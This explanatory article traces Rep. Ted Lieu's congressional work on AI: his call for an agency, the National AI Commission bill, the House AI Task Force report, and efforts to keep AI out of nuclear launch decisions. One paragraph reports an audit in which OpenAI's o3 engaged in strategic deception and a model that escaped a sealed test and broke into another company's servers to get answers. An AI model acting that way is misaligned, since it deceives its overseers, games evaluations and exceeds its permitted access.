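# Ted Lieu's efforts in Congress to regulate AI and keep it out of nuclear launch decisions

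## Who Ted Lieu is and why he called for an AI agency

Ted Lieu is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives who has argued since January 2023 that Congress must regulate artificial intelligence. He first called for a federal agency devoted to AI. Since then he has sponsored bills to set up an expert commission and to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own, and in July 2026 he proposed giving the government the power to shut down dangerous AI systems.

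Lieu represents California's 36th District, on the coast of Los Angeles County. His family moved from Taiwan to the United States when he was three. He earned a computer science degree at Stanford and a law degree at Georgetown, then served as an Air Force lawyer and retired from the reserves as a colonel in 2021, according to the Beverly Hills Courier (2023). When TIME profiled him in 2023, he was one of only three of the 535 members of Congress with a computer science degree. He has served in the House since 2015 and became vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, the group of all House Democrats, in 2023. Daily Bruin's *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair* (2026) reported that his colleagues elected him caucus chair, the fourth-ranking Democratic post in the House, on 18 November 2026 and that he takes over in January.

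A House bill goes first to the committee that covers its subject. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. If the committee approves the bill, the full House votes, the Senate has to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Members introduce well over ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress, and a few hundred become law. Most never get a committee vote, and unfinished bills lapse when the Congress ends. Republicans have held the House majority since January 2023, so every chair who could advance the AI bills of Lieu, a Democrat, has come from the other party. To get round the committees, members who cannot get a vote on their own bill often try to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence policy law that Congress has passed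 every year for more than six decades.

### The op-ed of January 2023

Lieu made his case in a New York Times op-ed, *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, published on 23 January 2023. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which had been public for less than two months, wrote the opening paragraph after Lieu asked it for an attention-grabbing start to an op-ed on why government should regulate AI. The paragraph described a world with autonomous weapons roaming the streets, biased systems making decisions about people's lives, and hackers using AI for devastating attacks. Lieu told readers that the result surprised him and matched his own views.

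In the part he wrote himself, Lieu describes more familiar harms. He calls some merely disruptive, such as teachers and newspaper editors struggling to tell a machine's writing from a person's, or deepfakes passing for real photographs. As an example of deadly harm, he cites a crash at Thanksgiving 2022, when a Tesla apparently malfunctioned in "full self-driving" mode and stopped suddenly in a San Francisco tunnel. Nine people were injured, though Lieu adds that nobody had fully established the cause. He also blames social media algorithms for helping to radicalise foreign terrorists and white supremacists at home. He objects to facial recognition because it is less accurate for people with darker skin, so the police may misidentify innocent people, and because it makes surveillance cheap. Madison Square Garden had just used it to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing the company.

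Nearly everything on that list comes from older, specialised software, and ChatGPT appears only among the nuisances. Such software is usually part of a product or service that some agency already oversees. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, could investigate the tunnel crash without any new law.

Lieu wants to regulate only some AI. In the op-ed, he contrasts a smart toaster, which Congress can probably leave alone, with an autonomous car that can go over 100 miles an hour. MeriTalk reported that at an event in September 2023 he spoke of a large ocean of AI that lawmakers need not care about and a small lake that they should. His test seems to be how much harm the machine containing the software can do to people. That test easily separates toasters from cars, but it is harder to apply to ChatGPT, which isn't built into a machine and has no fixed use.

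Lieu ran into this difficulty himself two years later, when he used an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, for his Los Angeles Times op-ed *AI isn't just standing by. It's doing things* (2025). The agent looked up the submission rules, drafted the pitch and sent in the piece. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), he disclosed that he had opened a new email account for the experiment because he could not predict what the agent would do in his real one. A model that only drafts a pitch is about as dangerous as the toaster, but giving it an inbox and a credit card brings its risk somewhat closer to the car's.

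Three days after the New York Times piece, Lieu used ChatGPT again. He told it to act as Congressman Ted Lieu and write a resolution in support of Congress focusing on AI, according to his office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He introduced the result unedited on 26 January. Roll Call (2023) counted 168 words, and the law firm Akin Gump, in *Introduction of First-Ever AI-Generated Federal Legislation* (2023), lists it as H.Res. 66. After four "whereas" clauses, it states that the House "supports Congress focusing on AI" so that its development is "safe, ethical, and respects the rights and privacy of all Americans". A resolution of this type records the opinion of one chamber and is not legally binding. The text mentions neither regulation nor an agency, so Lieu's actual proposal is still found in the op-ed.

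### The argument for an agency

The op-ed's reasoning comes down to four claims:

1. Congress cannot pass a separate law for each use of AI.
2. An agency is nimbler than Congress, has expert staff and can reverse its own errors.
3. There is a precedent in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs even though their effects on the body are complicated and poorly understood.
4. A whole new agency would not pass Congress in one go, so a temporary commission should first advise on how to build it.

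Lieu argues that Congress cannot write a separate law for each use of AI, and he cites his own bill on facial recognition by law enforcement as evidence. He and his staff spent over two years writing it with privacy and technology experts, and he expected finding the votes to take even longer. He did not rule out narrow laws, and told TIME that Congress could still legislate on "certain discrete problems". His example is a persuasive reason to leave the details to an agency, but it does not show that a new one is needed, since many agencies already exist.

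Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports this objection with a historical comparison. "America did not have a Federal Internet Agency or National Software Bureau", he wrote in a passage that Reason quotes, and he thinks it doesn't need a Department of AI either. Lieu has conceded part of this. In August 2023 he told a Rotary Club audience that for cars, trains and planes, "we need to have more regulators at all these agencies" who understand AI, the Beverly Hills Courier reported. This approach, in which each existing agency handles AI in its own field, is called sectoral regulation.

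Sectoral regulation leaves a gap for general-purpose models, which belong to no single field. Senator Michael Bennet, who proposed a commission to oversee large digital platforms, argued for a new body on the podcast Technically Optimistic. He said that when Congress has recognised that it could not regulate a new technology itself, it has delegated the job to agencies such as the FDA and the Federal Communications Commission. Lieu got a better example in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export control directive to deal with two Anthropic models whose safeguards it thought too weak, and the models went offline. Lieu called this improvising with a "blunt trade instrument". Thierer's side can also cite the case, because an existing agency did act, but the department had to rely on trade law to do it.

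The record of the FDA, which Lieu chose as his model, casts doubt on the claim that agencies are nimble. The FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after patients in Europe could get it, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that this and related delays cost thousands of lives a year. If those figures are anywhere near right, they also weaken the claim about reversing errors, because an agency may never learn of the people who died waiting for a good product, while it hears quickly about a harmful one it approved.

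The propranolol case, though, is an argument only against requiring approval before sale. Lieu does not ask for that power in his op-ed, and he leaves the agency's structure, scope and standards to the commission. In his 2025 op-ed, he said that, at a minimum, companies deploying large language models at scale should disclose their safety tests, the results and their security measures. In 2026 he cited the FDA's orders to take contaminated food off the shelves, which come after the food is on sale. A regulator that could require disclosure and order recalls would delay products far less than a drug-approval office would, but it would also catch fewer problems before sale.

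Expert staff may not settle as much as Lieu hopes. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, find little consensus on which harms regulation should address. They also say that computer scientists propose measures that may be illegal, while lawyers propose measures that may be technically impossible. An agency could employ both, but it would still need Congress to decide which harms it should address.

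### How far the FDA comparison holds

Lieu compares AI to drugs because neither is fully understood. Nobody fully understands how a molecule will act in millions of different bodies, he writes, but Congress created a drug regulator anyway. In April 2025 he said of language models, "We don't actually know how these [models] work", according to his office's *California lawmaker Ted Lieu discusses AI regulation and legislative efforts* (2025). The FDA can regulate drugs without fully understanding them because it can rely on trials, in which a company gives a fixed compound at a fixed dose to patients with a stated illness and records what happens to them.

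Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, sees several problems with FDA-style approval for AI. Carpenter (2024) examines "approval regulation", in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and makes a licence depend at least partly on them. He argues that a simplistic version would suit the most advanced models badly. The product is hard to define because developers update a model after release and customers retrain it or connect it to other software, whereas a pill stays the same. The harms are also more deeply uncertain than a drug's side effects, because nobody can put sensible probabilities on them, and they may spread from one system to another.

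Thierer and Neil Chilson reject the idea outright in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), where they describe licensing as part of an "onslaught" of algorithmic regulation. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in the AI Now Institute's survey of the debate, instead favour requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) widely, and possibly to develop one. They point out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and they cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported pre-approval of certain AI systems.

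Carpenter's objection is the more damaging of the two, because it would apply even if everyone wanted an FDA for AI. But it is an objection to copying the drug-approval process, and Lieu only needs the FDA as an example of Congress handing a poorly understood technology to specialists, which it is. The comparison has also spread further than its critics expected in 2023. Kevin Hassett, director of President Trump's National Economic Council, has said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug".

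Another worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Congressman Ted Lieu* (Selvin, 2023) reports that Sarah T. Roberts, a UCLA professor who studies AI, supported Lieu's commission but feared that it would be "too beholden to industry". She wanted public conversations instead of closed meetings with invited guests. Lieu also objected when senators met technology executives in private in September 2023, saying the public had no idea what the executives had told them. Openness helps, but much of the expertise on advanced AI would still be inside the companies an agency would regulate, and the agency's staff might hope to work for those companies next.

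Lieu was probably right that an agency could not pass at once. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a new AI regulator in a 2023 framework, and Congress has not created one. But going in steps takes longer, and Roberts already thought it was "so late in the game". Lieu's two answers that year were in tension. He told Selvin that nothing stopped Congress from passing rules while a commission worked. Yet he also said that lawmakers could move too early, and that if someone asked him to regulate AI the following week, "I don't know how we would even define it", according to MeriTalk.

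### Three kinds of danger

In a TEDx talk in Los Angeles, which his office summarised in *Rep Lieu TEDx Talk* (November 2025), Lieu called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible. He again cited the FDA, which Congress gave its modern form in the 1930s after more than 100 people died from a medicine containing antifreeze. Lieu wants lawmakers to act on AI before people die, though the FDA's history suggests that Congress usually doesn't act that early. He then sorted the dangers into AI that can destroy the world, AI that can kill individuals and AI that can do other significant harm.

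He had used this scheme since 2023, and in his speeches that year he proposed a different remedy for each kind of danger. He wants to ban outright any AI that could destroy the world, such as a machine that can launch a nuclear weapon. AI that can kill individuals is mostly in vehicles, and there he wants better-trained staff at the existing regulators. He finds the remaining harms, such as biased hiring software and faulty facial recognition, the hardest to address. A new agency would therefore have much less to do under this scheme than under the op-ed's proposal. AI agents are also hard to place in the scheme, because an agent that breaks into computer systems might empty one bank account or cut the power to a hospital, and nobody can say beforehand which of the three kinds of danger it belongs to.

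Lieu readily brings up the risk of AI causing human extinction, but he treats it as something the law should prevent and spends little time on how likely it is. Asked about copyright in BakerHostetler's *The Cloakroom with Peter Roskam* in June 2026, he answered that his first concern was "let's not have AI kill us all", mentioned his work on nuclear launch, and moved on to the lawsuits by authors.

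His view of how AI might cause a catastrophe has changed more. In 2023 he told the Rotary Club that AI is a tool and "not sentient", so the danger lay in what people connected it to. By June 2025 he was citing an OpenAI audit in which the model o3 engaged in strategic deception, and he warned that such behaviour becomes dangerous once a model can act on its own. In August 2026 he wrote about an OpenAI model that had escaped a sealed test and broken into another company's servers to find the answers. He wrote that the model had no malice and was "just trying to finish its homework", which he thought should scare readers more. An op-ed from the next month, excerpted on his office's *Artificial Intelligence* page, describes hypothetical household robots that are helpful but have no moral principles, and that learned from everything humanity has produced, including torture and biological weapons.

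Lieu still wants the United States to lead in AI. He told TIME in 2023 that the country should avoid rules that harm innovation if other countries are not adopting them, unless the rules are necessary. On 15 July 2026, at a conference held by the newspaper The Hill, he said he was "still freaked out by AI" and that it had "accelerated much more quickly than I thought possible", according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026).

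## The commission Lieu proposed and the task force the House created

On 20 June 2023, five months after his op-ed, Lieu introduced a bill to create the commission he had called for. The *National AI Commission Act* (2023), or H.R. 4223, proposed a temporary expert body in the legislative branch to advise Congress on regulating AI. Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced it with him, and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned a companion bill in the Senate.

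### Who would have sat on the AI commission

The AI commission would have had 20 members, ten from each party's side. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat in each chamber would each have appointed three, and the president the other eight. The president would have chosen four of the eight freely and picked the other four from two lists of five names, two from each list. The opposing party's leaders in the House and the Senate would each have submitted one list. The members would then have elected a co-chair from each side. The bill sets no voting rule, so the commission could have deadlocked ten to ten over its final report.

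Every member needed a background in at least one of four fields: computer science or AI; civil society, which includes ethics, civil liberties and the creative community; industry and workforce; and government, including national security. No field could supply a majority, but ten technology executives and ten computer scientists employed by AI companies would satisfy this rule. The bill also has no conflict-of-interest rule and doesn't require the commission to meet in public. Roberts, the UCLA professor who feared that the commission would be too close to industry, could have cited either omission.

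Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticises AI companies, was more hopeful. Lieu's office printed his endorsement in *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023). He thought the commission's independence was "especially critical" for finding a path between no regulation and regulation that favours established companies. The bill would not have required the party leaders to pick a balanced group, though they might well have done so.

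### Its questions and its deadlines

The commission would have had three main jobs. It would review how federal agencies divide oversight of AI and whether they have the capacity for it. It would recommend "any governmental structures that may be needed" and consider whether one of them could oversee powerful general-purpose systems. It would also develop a binding approach that sorts uses of AI by risk, from unacceptable to minimal, much as the European Union was then doing in its AI Act.

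Lieu had softened his position on an agency by this point. In the op-ed, which the privacy professionals' association IAPP quoted, he wanted the commission to advise on "how to structure a federal agency to regulate A.I." Under the bill, the commission could have decided that the country didn't need an agency, but its final report still had to set out a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework".

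Leaving the agency question open probably helped Lieu find supporters, because they wanted different things. Jason Oxman, who led the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, praised policymakers for trying to understand AI before considering how to regulate it. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted a central authority to oversee the most powerful systems. Lisa Gilbert of the consumer group Public Citizen said that a commission to advise on regulation and a possible new agency "just makes sense". All three could back the bill, but at least one would have disliked the commission's answer. Michael Karanicolas, a technology law specialist at UCLA, also supported the bill and said the real test would come with the findings.

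The bill set a short timetable. If President Biden had signed it on the day Lieu introduced it, the president and the party leaders would have had until 4 August 2023 to name the members. The commission would have owed an interim report, with proposals for any urgent action, by February 2024 and a final report by August 2024. A year later, it would have revised its advice in a follow-up report and then closed within 30 days. But the deadline for the interim report depended on when all 20 members had been appointed, so any of the five people making appointments could have delayed the work by leaving a seat empty.

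The bill would have required federal agencies to give the commission information on request. It would not have given the commission the power to compel private companies, which hold much of the important information about AI. If the commission couldn't get the documents or testimony it needed, it would have had to notify the relevant committees of Congress and investigators.

### Whether a commission means delay

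Congress sometimes uses commissions to put off a decision, and Buck's statement supporting the bill gives some reason to worry about this. He wanted Congress to consider expert opinions "before the government takes action". Roberts, who thought in 2023 that it was already late, put more weight on acting quickly.

Lieu had anticipated the problem. A clause near the start of the bill states Congress's opinion that the Act should not prevent AI legislation before the commission reports. Such a clause has no legal force, however, and a committee chair who disliked an AI bill could still have argued for waiting for the experts.

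Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed that Congress act on AI urgently while the commission worked on strategy for the next decade. That is sensible, but Congress could have acted urgently without a commission and didn't. By February 2024 efforts to pass AI legislation had stalled despite a year of forums and proposals, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). Since Congress was making so little progress, the objection that a commission would delay action is weaker.

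Lieu also has a precedent in his favour. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the NDAA it passed in 2018, received the final report in March 2021, and put some of the proposals into later defence laws. But that commission dealt with defence and competition with China, on which the parties agree more easily than on regulating companies.

The House sent Lieu's bill to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day he introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB4223* shows no action after that. The bill had ten cosponsors, five from each party, according to *National AI Commission Act*, a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker. Despite this bipartisan support, it never got a committee vote, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

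### The Task Force

By then the House had tried a task force instead. On 20 February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, and each appointed twelve members (Speaker Mike Johnson's office, 2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, chaired it, and Lieu was co-chair. Other members included Eshoo, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Darrell Issa and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying part time for a master's degree.

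The Task Force took over part of the job Lieu had wanted to give the commission, but it was a different kind of body:

| | AI commission (proposed in 2023) | Task Force (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 20 people with backgrounds in computing, civil society, industry or government | 24 members of the House |
| Independence | A separate body whose members serve until it closes | Sitting politicians, appointed by their party leaders and working with the House committees |
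| Legal basis | An act of Congress | An announcement by the two House leaders |
| Mandate | Three reports, including a binding regulatory framework | One report with principles, recommendations and policy proposals |

Task Force members could introduce and vote for whatever they recommended, which outside experts cannot do, although GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* noted that the Task Force as a body would not write legislation. The Task Force could also start at once, whereas the commission first needed approval from both chambers and the president.

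The Task Force's membership made it unlikely to recommend a new agency. Of the eleven House members who had sponsored the commission bill, five of them Republicans, only Lieu and Eshoo, both Democrats, joined the Task Force. Johnson and Jeffries chose people to represent the committees with authority over AI issues. Each of those committees oversees agencies in its own field, and some would probably have lost influence to a new regulator.

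### The report of December 2024

The Task Force met with more than 100 experts and delivered its report on 17 December 2024, ten months after the announcement. The report has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) gives its length as 253 pages, while *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives 273.

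The Task Force sets out seven principles for Congress. Lawmakers should check whether a problem with AI is really new before they legislate, promote innovation, protect people from harm, and help the government use AI. They should also rely on sectoral regulation, move in small steps, and keep humans at the centre of AI policy.

The argument for sectoral regulation is that existing agencies know their fields. A banking regulator understands lending, so it can judge a lending algorithm better than a general AI regulator. The Task Force also wants Congress to give these agencies the tools and expertise to deal with AI, which is close to what Lieu told his Rotary Club audience in 2023.

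The argument for small steps is that AI changes too quickly for Congress to write one final law, so it should deal with particular problems as they become clear and return to them later. This is hard to reconcile with Lieu's op-ed. Without a new agency, either existing agencies must have enough legal power to act, or Congress must pass the long series of narrow laws that he had said it could not manage.

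Many of the recommendations are for research, standards or further study, but several address specific problems. The Task Force recommends in its civil rights chapter keeping a human in the loop for highly consequential decisions, so that a person is involved before the machine's decision takes effect. It reasons that AI can make flawed or discriminatory decisions and that a person may be able to spot and correct them. How well this works depends on whether the person has the time and information to disagree. An official who approves hundreds of automated decisions a day may catch very few mistakes.

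The Task Force wants Congress to support liability standards for AI in healthcare. If a doctor follows a wrong diagnosis from an AI system and a patient suffers, it is often unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer should pay. With clearer standards, hospitals would know what risk they take on when they buy such a system, and developers would have a reason to test it properly.

The Task Force also recommends writing the National AI Research Resource into law, according to Beyer's statement in the Augusta Free Press article *House Task Force on AI Releases First Report of Recommendations*. The resource gives researchers access to computing power and data that few universities could afford. It would help people outside AI companies study advanced AI, but it would place no duty on the companies themselves.

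The Task Force does not take a side on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. It explains that Congress can set a federal floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't, and that either raises complicated legal questions. It recommends studying the rules that already apply to AI in each sector. House Republicans went much further five months later, when the Energy and Commerce Committee proposed to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, as Zweifel-Keegan reported in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*. That attempt failed, and by November 2025 Republican leaders were considering another, according to a report by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

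### What the Task Force left out

The 15 chapters cover government use, preemption, data privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and work, intellectual property, content authenticity, open and closed systems, energy, small business, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. None is about catastrophic risk, loss of control over AI, or artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can). None covers nuclear weapons either, although Lieu had introduced his nuclear launch bill the year before.

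The Task Force touches on mass-casualty weapons in its chapter on open and closed systems. It found limited evidence at the time for restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify. It recommended evaluating how AI might add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and continuing to monitor the risks of open models. There the Task Force is concerned with people misusing AI, which is a different problem from a model deceiving its developers or escaping a test, as in the cases Lieu cited in 2025 and 2026.

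The report is therefore mostly about the third of the three kinds of danger in Lieu's speeches, harms that neither kill people nor destroy the world. It has no chapter on cars, his usual example of AI that can kill individuals. The members acknowledged that they had not fully explored many significant issues and that the report was not the final word, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). The incidents that now trouble Lieu most had not yet happened when the report came out. But people were already arguing about loss of control in 2023, when Klein endorsed Lieu's bill and compared the risks of advanced AI with those of nuclear weapons and pandemics.

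### Reactions and results

In *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said the task force's findings and recommendations closely matched the Chamber's call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach".

The Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and industrial laboratories, was less satisfied. In *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), it praised what the members had written about research, and it had a similar view of a Senate report from that May. It said legislation now had to follow. Lieu agreed, at least in public, and called the House report "only the first step", according to Government Technology.

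The timing made the next step harder. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) pointed out that Republicans were about to take control of both chambers and the White House. The Task Force belonged to the outgoing Congress, and its recommendations did not bind the new one.

Few later measures can be traced to the report with any confidence. Beyer said that the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill he was already co-leading, would carry out the recommendation on the National AI Research Resource, and he and Obernolte reintroduced it in March 2025. The Task Force had supported an existing bill, so the idea did not originate in the report.

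The same is true of the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This fits the Task Force's recommendation to give victims of synthetic content the tools they need. But senators had introduced the bill in June 2024, six months before the report, and it would probably have passed anyway.

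### What became of the agency

The Task Force endorsed sectoral regulation, in effect rejecting Lieu's call for a single AI regulator. Its reasons are good for banks, hospitals and other fields that already have an agency, but they do not address the gap that sectoral regulation leaves in oversight of general-purpose models. Lieu's bill would have required the commission to study who could oversee such models, but the Task Force's report has no chapter on that question.

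Lieu co-chaired the Task Force and supported its report, perhaps because a bipartisan group was unlikely to agree on anything stronger. He used the comparison with the FDA again in his TEDx talk, and his office's *Leadership on Artificial Intelligence* still describes the commission bill as a way to get advice on "any new regulatory body that may be necessary".

Lieu's most prominent recent bill, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would give the power to shut down dangerous systems to an existing agency, the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has also moved beyond regulating AI field by field. His FRONTIER Act, introduced with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would subject frontier models to oversight regardless of what customers use them for.

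## Human control of nuclear launch

Lieu's usual example of AI that could destroy the world is a machine that can launch a nuclear weapon. In the spring of 2023, he introduced a bill to prevent that. Don Beyer and Ken Buck joined him in the House, where the bill gathered 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Senate version with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Lieu's later shutdown bill also requires human control of machines, but the nuclear bill is much narrower and its wording is easier to test.

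### The funding ban and its definitions

Markey's version, the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), is a funding ban. It forbids spending federal money in any year to use "an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" for either of two purposes:

- "to launch a nuclear weapon"; or
- "to select or engage targets" with a view to launching one.

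The bill takes its definition of an autonomous weapons system from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. Such a system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The bill uses the definition in force on the day it is enacted, so the Pentagon could not loosen the ban by rewriting the directive.

Meaningful human control means human control of both "the selection and engagement of targets" and "the time, location, and manner of use". A system does not meet this definition if a person selects the target but a machine determines when the weapon is used.

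The ban itself does not mention AI, which appears in the bill's title and in a non-binding clause stating Congress's opinion that AI should not make any decision to launch. The ban would therefore apply equally to a simple automatic trigger made of sensors and switches. It requires control by a human but does not specify the president. It restricts money spent to *use* such a system, so the Pentagon could probably still research or even build one, provided that nobody put it into service.

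However, the bill doesn't define "control" or set a minimum for how much time and information a person must have when deciding.

### Why the sponsors wanted a law

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out its nuclear strategy, had already promised to keep a human in the loop for every step critical to advising the president on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons, or to carrying out the president's decision. But a later administration can replace such a review without asking Congress, while repealing a law requires passing another one.

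John Tierney, a former congressman who led the arms control group Council for a Livable World, endorsed the bill in May 2023 because it would write existing Pentagon policy into law. He called this "one more necessary step" in protecting the arsenal. The sponsors also cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and then seek similar commitments from Russia and China. A law would make that request more credible because it would already bind the United States.

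The sponsors also argue that nuclear weapons outside meaningful human control cannot comply with the law of war, citing a treaty that prohibits attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. This argument is less persuasive, because a nuclear strike that a president personally orders may kill just as many civilians. Lieu gave a better reason in 2024, when he said that even the most advanced models "can have errors and can hallucinate".

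### Four hard cases

The bill would forbid the Pentagon from operating a system that launches missiles automatically when sensors detect approaching enemy warheads, even if officers had chosen the targets years earlier, because the sensors would determine the time of launch. If writing the launch conditions in advance counted as controlling the time, almost any automatic weapon would meet the definition of human control.

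The bill would probably allow a launch system in which an officer makes the final decision. The Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", worked roughly like this by most accounts. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, it gave a few duty officers in a bunker the authority to launch. Those officers would meet Lieu's definition, which requires only that they be human.

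The ban on selecting targets probably doesn't cover software that only drafts a list of targets for a president to approve. Such software cannot engage anything, so it isn't an autonomous weapons system, and a president who can cross out targets still controls the selection. That answer is harder to accept if the president has five minutes to approve hundreds of targets that no officer has checked. The ban clearly does cover a nuclear-armed drone that a president orders into the air and that then chooses its own target.

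An AI warning system could start a nuclear war by wrongly reporting an attack, if the president believed the warning and ordered a launch. The bill does not cover this case, because a warning network is not a weapons system and the president would have chosen the target, the time and the manner of use.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. An officer who has watched an AI system give the right answer thousands of times might find it harder to doubt its next answer.

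The bill is weaker on warnings of attack than the policy it came from. The Nuclear Posture Review requires a human in the loop for actions that inform the president's decision, which include warnings of attack. The bill quotes this requirement in its findings, but its ban doesn't cover warnings.

The bill cannot restrict another country's launch system, because Congress controls only American spending. A Russian or Chinese system could launch by mistake even if the Pentagon followed the rules carefully, so the sponsors' interest in foreign commitments matters.

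### From a funding ban to a statement of policy

In July 2023 Lieu proposed an amendment to the 2024 NDAA, as Kasperowicz (2023) reported in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill*. It would have required the Pentagon to set up a system ensuring that "meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon". Two Republicans, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona and Zachary Nunn of Iowa, supported it along with several Democrats. But House Republicans were to decide which of the more than 1,300 proposed amendments got a vote, and Lieu's did not become law.

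Lieu got further in 2024, when the House Armed Services Committee agreed to put the bill's language into the 2025 NDAA, according to *Ted Lieu*, a short profile on the website of the Presidential Prayer Team, a religious group. Lieu thanked Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, for championing it in the committee. He said that if the president signed the provision, it would ensure that a human, not a machine, decided whether to launch.

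President Biden signed the 2025 NDAA that December, with Section 1638 in place of the funding ban. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the section in full in its entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section begins with Congress's opinion that AI could strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications, provided it doesn't make the country's most important weapons easier to compromise. It then states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

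The automatic retaliation system shows how much weaker Section 1638 is than Lieu's bill. The bill would make it unlawful to spend money operating the system, and an official who knowingly did so might face discipline or even prosecution under federal spending laws. Under Section 1638, operating it would only go against declared policy, and the section sets no penalty for that. The Pentagon's lawyers could also argue that a president who approved the system beforehand had already taken the necessary human action.

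Section 1638 covers one danger that Lieu's bill leaves out. It lists "the validation of communications from command authorities" among the safeguards that AI should not compromise. An AI system that authenticated a forged launch order would compromise this safeguard, even if a human crew then fired the missile.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop Section 1638, welcomed it enthusiastically. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, said in Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that there had previously been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems", which makes Section 1638 the first. Encode also described the section as ensuring that final authorisation stays "firmly under human control", but it cannot ensure this because the clause uses the word "should".

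The original bill lapsed in January 2025, and AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) marks it as defunct. Lieu doesn't seem to have reintroduced it. When he returned to the subject in 2026, he relied on Section 1638. By then, other members had taken over the effort to pass stronger legislation.

### The 2027 defence bill

The best chance of a binding rule is now in the Senate. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA, which would categorically prohibit using AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the draft's language on autonomy to a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted that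 language. The association credits Lieu, Markey, Beyer and Buck with seeking the nuclear prohibition in 2023.

The committee did not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed one in a separate bill eight days earlier. The draft would stop the automatic retaliation system, as Lieu's bill would have done, but software could go on recommending targets. The draft might not stop the nuclear-armed drone. If a president decides to launch it and it then picks a city on its own, the Pentagon could argue that a human made the only decision the draft covers.

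Other parts of the draft may help a little. They would require autonomous weapons in general to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of how they chose their targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

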